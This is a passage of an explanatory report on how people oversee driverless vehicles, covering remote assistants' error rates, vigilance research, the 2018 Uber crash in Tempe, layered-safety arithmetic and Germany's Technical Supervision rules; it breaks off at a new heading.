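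Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, had ten people watch eight clips of driving scenes and describe aloud what was happening and what might happen next. The participants moved back and forth between understanding the scene and predicting, rather than finishing one before starting the other. An assistant who sees only a still picture may therefore lack part of what she uses to understand a scene, which is a reason to like the rewind function in Waymo's tool. With ten people and no right answers to compare theirs with, the study could not measure accuracy.

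The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has done some of the most detailed work on the design of remote assistants' workstations. In *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl, 2021), control-centre professionals tried a clickable mock-up. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) tested a working prototype in simulated scenarios, in which participants gave vehicles high-level guidance but did not steer. Participants in both studies generally rated the designs well. The studies mostly measured usability, workload and how well people felt they understood the situation. They show that people can do the job with such a screen, but not how often they would approve something dangerous on an ordinary shift.

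A short experiment can hardly measure how well people catch rare hazards. If 30 people each handle ten requests and 2% of the requests are hazardous, the experiment contains only six hazards. Researchers can include more, but then hazards are no longer rare, and participants are likely to catch a larger share of them than they would at work.

The evidence on displays is also mostly indirect. The 2026 simulator experiment on remote driving and the Manitoba work on farm machines varied what people saw on screen, but neither asked them to answer a question from a stopped vehicle.

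### Checking the assistants

Companies mostly try to control errors through hiring, training and work rules. Aurora's specialists need at least five years of driving history and a clean record. They complete coursework, shadowing and supervised practice, and the company limits personal device use and irrelevant conversation in their workspace. They work 12-hour shifts, by day or night, with breaks away from the desk and a procedure for reporting fatigue. May Mobility's assistants fill in a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are sober and well rested, and a manager also assesses them. These are sensible precautions against assistants who are unfit for work, but they do little about a rested, qualified assistant who is used to harmless requests.

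When a specialist makes a mistake, Aurora investigates how it happened and may change its tools or procedures. This is a good way to handle errors, but it works only for those Aurora notices.

Airports have dealt with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the airport learns how many she misses. A robotaxi company could do the same with recorded scenes for which it knows the right answers. With 50 recorded hazards, it could usually tell an assistant who misses 10% from one who misses 30%, because the first would miss about five and the second about 15.

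The recordings would also make hazards less rare. Adding 89 hazardous scenes to the 1,000 requests in the example would raise their share from 2% to 10%. At 10%, volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed 16% of targets, compared with up to 30% when targets were rarer. The added scenes would take about 9% more of the assistants' time. During a surge like the San Francisco power cut, the company would have to switch the tests off, so assistants would lose the practice and feedback just when they were busiest.

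## Can people keep watch over a machine that does not ask?

An assistant who receives a request knows which vehicle needs help and roughly what the problem is, though she may still answer wrongly. A person who has to override a machine must notice the trouble unprompted, decide that the machine won't deal with it, and act in time. Safety drivers in test vehicles and the dozer supervisors at the Wilpinjong mine do this job.

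Suppose the van is passing the parked lorry at 10 mph when a cyclist appears. The operator takes two seconds to notice him and half a second to press the stop button, and the video and the command each take 150 milliseconds to arrive. The van travels about 12.5 metres, roughly the length of the lorry, before it begins to brake. If she spends the first five seconds looking at another vehicle, the van travels another 22 metres.

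### How attention declines

Research on this problem began in the Second World War. British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test, which he described in 1948. People watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and had to report an occasional double step.

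According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

People detect steadily less during a watch, but they do not stop noticing altogether. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University in Canada, includes results from three laboratories. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly more than half, over watches of 80 minutes and two hours.

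People in those three experiments had about 30 signals an hour to find, far more than a good driverless vehicle gives its operator. Suppose a test vehicle covers 140 miles in a shift and needs a person to intervene once every 10,000 miles. Its operator would act about once in 71 shifts, or every three and a half months. When the software was worse and she had to intervene every 100 miles, she would have acted once or twice a shift.

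Psychologists disagree about why watchers detect fewer signals over time. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or less willing to report one they are unsure of. They may also look away or daydream for a while. Some early researchers thought that unwillingness explained most misses when events came slowly, and that lost sensitivity explained more of them when events came fast. Recent work has challenged the claim about sensitivity, partly because watchers raise so few false alarms. The remedy depends on the cause, since a sharper camera picture might help an operator who can no longer pick out a cyclist but would not help one who is daydreaming.

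Experiments on watching several sources at once have had mixed results. In a 1963 experiment, people who monitored three displays began to get worse from the first signal. Other experiments used between six and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed signals throughout. When signals can appear in several places, people also look most at the places where signals are most likely. This is sensible, but it fails when trouble starts somewhere else, as it did at Wilpinjong, where the trainee was checking a different dozer.

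In a late-1970s experiment for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people spent two hours watching a simulated air traffic display with 16 targets. They had to report a change that appeared ten times every half hour, and they took significantly longer to notice it as the session went on. Pony.ai reportedly had one operator for every 20 robotaxis in 2025. If those operators have to spot trouble without being alerted, they are watching a similar number of targets for problems that appear much less often.

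### Why better automation is harder to watch

The best-known argument against having people monitor automation comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, she argued, but then leave people to do whatever could not be automated and to check that the automation works. She cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that skills fade without use. A safety driver who rarely steers must still take over when a situation is too difficult for the software.

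Her argument does not show that a watcher is useless. Someone who catches half of a machine's failures halves the harm from them, but only if the company doesn't drop other protections because it has a person watching.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how the reliability of automation affects the people checking it. People in a simplified flight simulator steered, managed fuel, and checked an automated system that monitored the engines. Those whose system was equally reliable throughout missed many more of its failures than those whose system's reliability kept changing. People caught failures well when checking the automation was their only task.

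Researchers call this complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. The experiment supports the common claim that better automation makes people worse monitors less strongly than it may seem, because it mainly compared automation of steady reliability with automation whose reliability changed. Still, it fits a safety driver whose vehicle behaves the same way every day and who also has a tablet to operate.

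### Taking over a car

Take-over time is how long a driver needs to resume control of a car that has been driving itself. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies that measured it. Average times were mostly a few seconds but varied widely. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already practised a take-over in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. Alerts by sound or vibration produced faster responses than a purely visual alert or no alert.

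These averages mostly describe people responding to an alert, so they are a poor guide to how fast someone would override a machine that gave none. A driver who takes three seconds to respond to a beep may take much longer to realise they need to act when there is no beep.

Supervising also seems to delay people's response to hazards. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers either drove themselves or supervised a system that steered and controlled speed but needed constant watching. Those supervising made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Most people anticipated hazards when they were driving themselves. Supervising made no consistent difference to when people first looked at a hazard, so the delay seems to have come after they saw it.

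*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. All six researchers worked at Volvo Cars. The drivers supervised automation that was highly reliable but that they knew was imperfect. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking straight at it.

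With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. The figure also combines cars with bags, and a driver might reasonably decide that a bag is safe to hit. But explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes either. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object, and that drivers must see the danger and also understand that they need to act. A remote operator looking at the right camera picture could make the same mistake.

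### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel. Uber required the operator to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The table follows the account in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

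| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still out of the path | Looking down |
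| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act, but the software did not alert the operator. After the delay, it would brake hard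 only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it was too late.

The arrangement relied on an operator who received no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. To stop short of the woman, the operator would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact. The software had been changing its classification of the object since 5.2 seconds before impact, and an alert triggered by those changes at 3.8 seconds would have left the operator 1.8 seconds to react before she had to brake. Many drivers need longer than that, but braking late would still have reduced the speed of the collision. However, such a trigger might also go off for many harmless objects.

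The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel more than half a kilometre. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it.

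The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start reacting. It concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the automation. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Two other factors it listed were that the pedestrian, who had drugs in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona supervised testing too loosely.

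Complacency may not be the right word for someone who started a video before her car had reached a public road, which looks more like breaking a rule than like attention that faded. But the conditions for complacency were all there. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, so operators had rarely seen their own cars hit something. The company had given her a performance award the previous quarter.

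Uber had also made her job harder. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she was using a phone. Supervisors could have watched the camera recordings, but rarely did.

### Shifts and breaks

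Breaks would not have prevented the Tempe crash, and investigators ruled out fatigue. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening and had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before. Yet most of what companies have published about attention concerns hours and rest. The table gives the rules for remote staff that Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo described to Senator Markey.

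| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, alternating between three and four days a week | Lunch and additional breaks, which staff must take away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including 6 hours 55 minutes of work | 10 minutes for every 75 minutes worked, and 30 minutes for lunch |
| Tesla | About 8.5 hours, including 7.5 hours of seated work, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, and 30 minutes for lunch |
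| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including overnight | Staff can log out when they need to |

Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave no hours. If Tesla's three breaks are evenly spaced, its operators sit for almost two hours at a stretch. May Mobility's 75-minute interval is much shorter, but detection in vigilance experiments usually falls in less than half that time.

This doesn't make the rules unsafe, because vigilance experiments test a different job. Someone who waits for requests gets an alert with each one, and between requests she can look away from the screen without missing anything. Assistants at Waymo and Tesla work this way. Zoox's description is less clear, because it says that its remote staff monitor the robotaxis in its fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. If monitoring includes watching for problems, the vigilance results apply and Zoox's staff would need much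 more frequent breaks.

The rules are better suited to ordinary tiredness, which also affects people who answer requests. Research on industrial accidents generally finds a higher risk late in long shifts and at night, and a 12-hour night shift combines the two. Aurora has some reasons for using 12-hour shifts. Its trucks run around the clock, two shifts a day need fewer handovers than three, and staff average 42 hours a week with at least three days off. May Mobility avoids night shifts because its remote staff finish by 6 pm, but it can do this only while its service is small.

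All four companies rely partly on staff to admit that they are tired, so the consequences of admitting it matter. Aurora forbids retaliation against people who report fatigue. May Mobility calls its measures non-disciplinary, and its managers also look for signs of fatigue during the day. Tesla says that operators who report symptoms need not continue, but also that drowsy or fatigued driving leads to immediate removal and possibly dismissal. A tired operator might therefore say nothing for fear of being removed or dismissed.

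### What keeps people watching

Telling people to concentrate doesn't work well. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, and the Volvo drivers crashed despite clear instructions.

Gaze monitoring does more to catch inattention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed cameras that alert operators who look away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The alert might not have saved the woman killed in Tempe. If it had come three seconds into the final glance, the operator would have had about one second to look up, understand and brake. But the operator would have triggered the alert many times before that, and a supervisor could have called her in after the 26.5-second glance, more than 20 minutes before the crash. Gaze monitoring still has the limit that the Volvo experiments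 exposed, because a camera can detect where a person is looking but not what she expects the car to do.

Some carmakers go further and switch the automation off when the driver seems inattentive. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a user who sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or on the phone, after which the car beeped and prompted them to take over. This gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but it also hands control to someone who has just stopped paying attention. For a vehicle with a remote operator, it would be better to stop, as the Wilpinjong dozers do when their operator fails to reconnect.

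There is strong laboratory evidence that frequent breaks help people keep watch. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour rest, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline in performance. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and slow responses. In another experiment that year, a longer interruption restored response times more than a shorter one.

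A remote centre could apply this by having two people take turns watching for half an hour each, though that doubles the staffing cost. Rotating people between watching and answering requests would be cheaper but is less certain to help, because the experiments mostly tested rests and short interruptions. Someone who has spent half an hour answering difficult requests may not come back refreshed.

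The evidence on giving watchers a second task is mixed. A little extra mental work can prevent the decline, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviewed experiments in which anything beyond a low level made performance worse. In the 1993 flight experiment, people missed failures when they had other tasks but caught them when they did not. The safest choice is probably a task that keeps the operator's attention on the scene, such as saying aloud what each nearby pedestrian is likely to do. Uber's tablet took attention away from the scene because operators had to look down to use it.

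Practice may help too. People who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. The test recordings that could keep remote assistants alert would also work for people who watch a machine. A safety driver could practise in a simulator where the car often fails, but would know that the real car seldom does.

Uber also went back to two operators per car. The NTSB approved, because the second person can spot hazards and remind the first of her duties. Nobody has shown how much this improves detection, and each operator may assume that the other is watching. The main advantage may be that an operator is less likely to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

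The remaining approach is to require less of the watcher. If a machine sounds an alert whenever its software is unsure, some of the watcher's job becomes answering alerts, which people do better than watching. But alerts don't help when the machine should ask and doesn't, and those cases are the main reason for having a watcher. A separate automatic system can catch some of them without anyone watching. The Volvo in the Tempe crash came with such a system, which included collision warning and automatic braking. Uber had switched it off during testing because the system's radar might have interfered with Uber's own. When testing resumed nine months after the crash, Uber had changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on.

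Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that system working and a driver who did nothing. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

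## How much safety do the layers add together?

The Volvo's own braking system, which Uber had switched off, might have helped in Tempe because it relied on neither Uber's software nor the operator. The layers around most driverless vehicles are less independent. How much safety they add together depends on how often each fails and whether they fail in the same situations.

### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle meets 10,000 hazardous cases where its own plan would be unsafe or illegal. It asks for approval in 95% of them, the operator wrongly approves 2% of the plans she sees, and the vehicle's own check then stops half of her wrong approvals. These numbers are invented.

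The vehicle fails to request approval in 500 cases and carries out the bad plan each time. It requests approval in the other 9,500, and the operator wrongly approves 190 plans. The check stops 95 of those and lets 95 through. So the vehicle does something unsafe or illegal in 595 cases, or 5.95%, and 500 of those come from missed requests. These actions usually won't cause a crash.

The table shows what happens when one number changes.

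| Change | Missed questions | Wrong approvals that go ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | 0.95% | 5.95% |
| The operator errs half as often (1%) | 5.00% | 0.48% | 5.48% |
| The vehicle misses half as many questions (2.5%) | 2.50% | 0.98% | 3.48% |
| The check catches only 10% of wrong approvals | 5.00% | 1.71% | 6.71% |
| The operator errs 30% of the time | 5.00% | 14.25% | 19.25% |

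Halving missed questions helps about five times as much as halving operator error, and even a perfect operator would only bring the total down to 5%. But this ranking depends on the operator erring only 2% of the time. The last row instead uses the rate at which radiologists missed cancers when cancers were rare, and operator error becomes the larger source of failures. With a check that catches half of wrong approvals, the two sources are equal when the operator errs about 10.5% of the time. No robotaxi company has published its assistants' error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the industry is above or below that level.

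The two sources also affect each other. Lowering the threshold for asking would reduce missed questions, but real hazards would then make up a smaller share of the requests the operator receives. If that raised her error rate from 2% to more than about 7%, the vehicle would be no safer than before.

The example also assumes that a vehicle is safe while it waits. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) questions this for remote assistance, arguing that a situation the automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage could itself create an unreasonable risk. If 1% of the vehicles that correctly stay put come to harm while waiting, that adds 0.94 percentage points, about as much as the operator's wrong approvals.

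### Failures with a common cause

The fourth row of the table describes a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections at once. In that row, the check catches 10% of wrong approvals instead of 50%. Suppose the check stops half of ordinary wrong approvals, such as approval of a path that runs too close to a parked car, but none of those in which whatever confused the vehicle also misled the operator. If four in five wrong approvals are of the second kind, the check stops half of the remaining fifth, which is 10% of the total.

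Four in five is a guess, but shared causes are probably common among requests, because vehicles send them when their software reads a scene badly. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) describes a person supporting the software when its modules fail or give uncertain results. That person does the module's job, usually with the same pictures. She may recognise an object that the software cannot, but she can't see through glare or a dirty lens.

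Information from another source would make the layers more independent. For school buses, that source may be the positions that tracking apps publish online, which Koopman has suggested Waymo could have used to avoid the buses. A position doesn't show whether the lights are flashing, but an assistant would know from it that the large yellow vehicle is a school bus on its route.

Vehicles in a fleet also share their software. If a car misjudged a type of scene it met only once a year, a fleet of 3,000 would meet the scene about eight times a day and could misjudge it every time. An update can introduce the same error in every car at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Shared software also lets one good fix repair every car, although Koopman counted two failed fixes for Waymo's school bus violations by early 2026.

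The layers also share the network, which carries the request, the answer and, in a mine, the positions of everyone nearby. When a radio trailer failed at the Western Australian mine, staff believed that every truck had lost its signal, and as a result two workers ended up next to trucks that could still move.

The San Francisco power cut, caused by a fire at a substation, overloaded the remote assistants and the emergency hotline together. Waymo says traffic was so bad that the police had to direct some junctions by hand. If an engineer had estimated that the assistants and the hotline would each be overwhelmed on one day in 100, multiplying those chances would have given one day in 10,000 for both. That figure would have been meaningless because the multiplication assumes the two overloads are independent, and a single fire led to both.

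### Do vehicles reject bad advice?

The companies answer worries about wrong approvals by saying that the vehicle makes the final decision. Their wording varies, although the summary by Markey's office attributes this assurance to all of them. Zoox makes the broadest claim, that its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Nuro says its system overrides inputs that could create a risk. Motional gives the example of an object in the planned path, and Waymo describes refusing unsafe "path suggestions". Aurora says its truck follows a suggestion only when it can do so safely, "to the full extent of its capability". In its published letter, Tesla describes limits on speed, connection quality and vehicle health, but does not plainly say that the car rejects bad advice.

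The narrower claims are easier to believe, because what a vehicle can reject depends on what it can measure.

| Operator's mistake | What the vehicle can compare it with | Will the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| She draws a path too close to a wall | Its measured distance from the wall | Very probably |
| She draws a path that a cyclist is about to enter | Its prediction of where he is going | Usually |
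| She says a lorry is parked when it is about to pull out | The lorry's movement | Yes, but perhaps only when the vehicle is alongside |
| She says a bus's signals are off when they are on | Its own uncertain reading of the signals | Only if its view has improved |

Koopman found in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that Waymo's assistants also appeared to handle questions like the last one, helping to decide what colour a traffic light is.

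A vehicle could still use an answer to such a question by combining it with its own estimate instead of replacing the estimate. Suppose a car estimates a 50% chance that a bus's signals are on, and assistants get this question wrong 2% of the time. A "No" would lower the chance to 2%, or to about 16% if the car had started at 90%. With the earlier cost of 10,000 for an error, driving on would cost an average of 200 in the first case and about 1,550 in the second, while asking someone else would cost 5. So a car that kept its own estimate would often have good reason to ask again. This assumes that whatever confused the car did not also mislead the assistant. Waymo has not said how its cars combine their own estimates with assistants' answers.

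Koopman thinks that in practice a remote operator's answer determines what the vehicle does. He imagines a streetcar driver who controls only stopping and going, then moves her to a remote centre and replaces her pedals with two buttons. Software now drives the streetcar and asks her when it can't tell whether a light is red or green. Finally, he has the buttons feed a machine-learning model instead of the motor controls. The designers have trained the model to act on her answer, because that was the reason for asking, so when she presses "go" the streetcar is almost certain to move. He concludes that sending her answer through the model changes nothing that matters for safety.

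In the conference slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) responds to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice with "Apparently not for school buses." Markey's office says more cautiously that the Austin case "casts doubt" on the claim. One case is enough to refute a claim that vehicles always reject dangerous advice, but it doesn't show how often they accept it, and it is weak evidence about the other six companies' software.

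Missy Cummings approaches the question from her work with drone crews. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) relays her account of an assistant who told a Waymo to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the remote video but had already turned red. A yellow light lasts a few seconds, and Waymo's assistants take a few seconds on average to answer, so a correct answer can be wrong by the time the car acts on it. If vehicles reliably rejected bad advice, neither this delay nor operator stress, which also worries Cummings, would matter much. Axios sums up her argument by calling remote operations a critical safety system.

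The companies have a reasonable reply. Motional's car evaluates its surroundings again at the moment it moves, and Zoox says the same principle protects against approvals based on out-of-date pictures. Waymo says its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles. That comparison is the company's own, but it covers the whole system, including any wrong approvals. It is good evidence that assistants' mistakes don't often injure people, but weaker evidence about red-light and school-bus violations, which usually cause no crash but could occasionally kill a child.

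I think the critics are right about questions of fact and the companies are mostly right about paths. The companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing how often their vehicles reject a human's answer to a factual question, and how many of those rejected answers were wrong.

### Remedies for wrong approvals

The cheapest remedy is to ask clearer questions. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that guidance must take a form that a vehicle can interpret safely and without ambiguity. The two-part question in Austin did not allow an unambiguous answer. A better version would ask what the red lights on the vehicle ahead are doing and offer "flashing", "off" and "cannot tell". Survey researchers know that a question's wording affects the answer and that some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. It is uncertain how strongly this applies to a trained assistant looking at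 a street, but a company could find out by showing its assistants recorded scenes and randomly varying the wording of the questions.

Confusing controls also produce wrong answers. Cummings describes drone operators who shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile. She also says that mode confusion, in which an operator misunderstands what state the machine is in, contributed to a recent crash in Orlando, and that game controllers on autonomous shuttle buses can cause this confusion. A "go" button should therefore look different from every other button and be placed away from "stay".

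A "cannot tell" answer would help only if companies didn't penalise assistants for giving it. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional's measures include successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. An assistant who studies a scene for 20 seconds and then answers "cannot tell" has taken longer and not resolved the request. The company would have to count this as a good answer and give the car something to do next, such as creeping forward for a better view.

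A second reviewer is the obvious protection against serious errors, but how much it helps depends on how similar the two reviewers' mistakes are. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), about centres that operate ships from shore, discusses methods for quantifying human error. One is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann developed and engineers use in settings such as nuclear power. THERP defines five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next person's. The table applies these levels to two reviewers who each err 2% of the time, when the vehicle moves only if both approve. The last column uses the other figures from the worked example.

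| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake | Both wrong | Hazardous cases that end badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2% | 0.04% | 5.02% |
| Low | 6.9% | 0.14% | 5.07% |
| Moderate | 16% | 0.32% | 5.15% |
| High | 51% | 1.02% | 5.48% |
| Complete | 100% | 2% | 5.95% |

Two people looking at the same washed-out picture are probably near the bottom of the table, where the second reviewer halves the errors at best. The second reviewer would catch more errors if they saw other camera angles or a later picture, and didn't know what the first had said. Reviewing every request twice would double the work, while reviewing only the most dangerous 5% twice would add about 5%, provided the software can identify those requests.

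Designers can also limit what an approval allows. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that any need a robotaxi has to move can wait until the bus has closed its door and turned off its signals. A car that has stopped for what might be a loading school bus could therefore be required to watch the vehicle for, say, 30 seconds without detecting a flashing light, even after a person approves moving. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind an empty parked bus, but that seems a minor drawback.

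For other manoeuvres, approval is useful only if it lets the vehicle do something it otherwise could not. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) simulates a design in which a remote operator loosens the planner's constraints, so that it can find a path outside the vehicle's normal operating conditions. The decision-making framework is modular, so this could be added without altering the original software. Loosening a constraint is risky if it stays loose. A safer permission would, for example, lift only the ban on crossing the centre line, for 30 metres and 20 seconds. May Mobility already blocks expired commands, though it describes this as a cybersecurity measure. The best real-world evidence for limits is Tesla's 10 mph cap, which seems to have kept its remote operators' crashes minor.

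Planted test scenes and audits help a company learn its assistants' error rate, and companies already use some form of both. Zoox says it regularly tests and audits its remote staff, Waymo's training uses playback of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations. The companies don't say whether any of these tests arrive unannounced among live requests, as tests do at airports. If assistants made no mistakes on 149 hazardous test scenes, a company could be 95% confident that their error rate on such scenes was below 2%. That is about two scenes for each of the 70 assistants Waymo has on duty at any time. One mistake would raise the number needed to about 240.

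Auditors who look at the same pictures have the same problem as second reviewers. They would do better to watch what the car recorded in the seconds after the answer. As a car drives past a bus, its side cameras may clearly show that the stop arms are out, even if its forward camera didn't. Auditors could also use this method on stops where the car never asked, to find some of the cases where it should have.

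Punishing mistakes may work against all of this. Waymo immediately decertifies an agent who makes a mistake until she completes remedial training, and May Mobility can dismiss staff who keep making errors. An assistant who realises a moment later that she misread a light is best placed to warn the car, so she shouldn't have a reason to keep quiet.

### Counting the operator in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that claims credit for its operators in a safety case asserts that they reduce the risk by a stated amount. The amount of credit they deserve depends on what the vehicle would do without them.

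If the vehicle would otherwise go ahead on its best guess, all 10,000 cases in the worked example would end badly without the operator, and she and the check prevent 94% of those outcomes. If the vehicle would otherwise stay where it is, only the 500 missed questions would end badly without her, and with her the number rises to 595. She then makes the hazardous cases slightly worse, but she gets vehicles moving again in the far more numerous harmless cases, which also clears the road for ambulances.

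Approval normally works the second way, and the companies' own statements imply the same. Aurora told Markey that its trucks operate safely without remote specialists, and Motional says its assistance is not a failsafe. A safety case should then give the operator no credit for preventing crashes, but it still has to count her wrong approvals as a source of risk, even if she only gives advice. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman rejects any suggestion that assistants have no role in safety, a view he thinks people base on the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance.

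Where a company does claim credit, it should claim it for the whole chain of steps and not just for her judgement. Koopman's slides list five:

1. The software detects the problem and makes the situation less dangerous.
2. The call for help gets through.
3. A skilled assistant is free, with urgent calls going first.
4. She comes to understand the scene.
5. She has the authority to act, or can reach someone who has.

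If each of the five steps worked 99% of the time and the failures were independent, all five would work about 95% of the time. But a shared cause such as a power cut can break the second and third steps together, so the safety credit for normal conditions shouldn't apply during a power cut. THERP uses "performance-shaping factors" to adjust a basic error rate for conditions like stress and poor displays. According to the 2025 maritime paper, human variability remains hard to model. Error rates from nuclear control rooms would be only a starting point for a robotaxi centre.

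Measured rates would be better, and Waymo must have some, since it scores its agents on correctness. A useful safety case would give the rate for hazardous scenes separately, because overall accuracy hides the mistakes that matter. It would also give the rate for each type of question, because the vehicle's check helps with some types much more than others. Waymo would have to measure again after each major software update. The software learns to handle the easier scenes first, so assistants who did well on last year's requests may do worse on the remaining ones.

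## What do laws and standards require of the person who approves?

Germany, and later California, introduced rules on who may approve a manoeuvre and which records a company must keep. Neither requires a safety case to include measured error rates for operators.

### Technical Supervision in Germany

The German parliament added driverless vehicles to the country's Road Traffic Act in 2021. The current text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), still carries the date of the original law. It creates a role called *Technische Aufsicht*, or Technical Supervision. The supervisor must be a natural person who can switch off the driving system and release manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. Under the Act, the case of the van behind the parked lorry would go like this:

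1. The van finds that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as the ban on crossing a solid line.
2. It stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights, which is the Act's version of a minimal risk condition.
3. It proposes a way past and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it.
4. She releases the manoeuvre, and the van carries it out itself.

In the fourth step, she must assess the manoeuvre and release it if the data "allow her to assess the situation" (in translation) and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. If glare has washed out the picture, she has no duty to release the manoeuvre. This comes close to making "cannot tell" a legally recognised answer, and it gives her grounds to refuse if an employer wants faster replies.

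She must also switch off the driving system "without delay" when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, respond to its reports about its condition, and contact the passengers at once when it has gone into a minimal risk condition. She doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. Under the Act, it must be able to drive without permanent monitoring by a supervisor and stop by itself if the radio link fails. In trials, however, the company must show that a supervisor at the scene will monitor a driverless vehicle throughout.

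For other situations that the vehicle cannot handle, the Act lets the supervisor specify a manoeuvre herself. The vehicle must check her manoeuvre and stop instead if it would endanger anyone. German law therefore requires the vehicle to make its own check, while American companies only promise one. But the check covers only danger to people, so it doesn't rule out a manoeuvre that is illegal but endangers nobody. The Act also describes only manoeuvres, so neither procedure clearly covers a supervisor who answers a factual question, as the Waymo agent did in the Austin school bus case.

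### Who may be a supervisor

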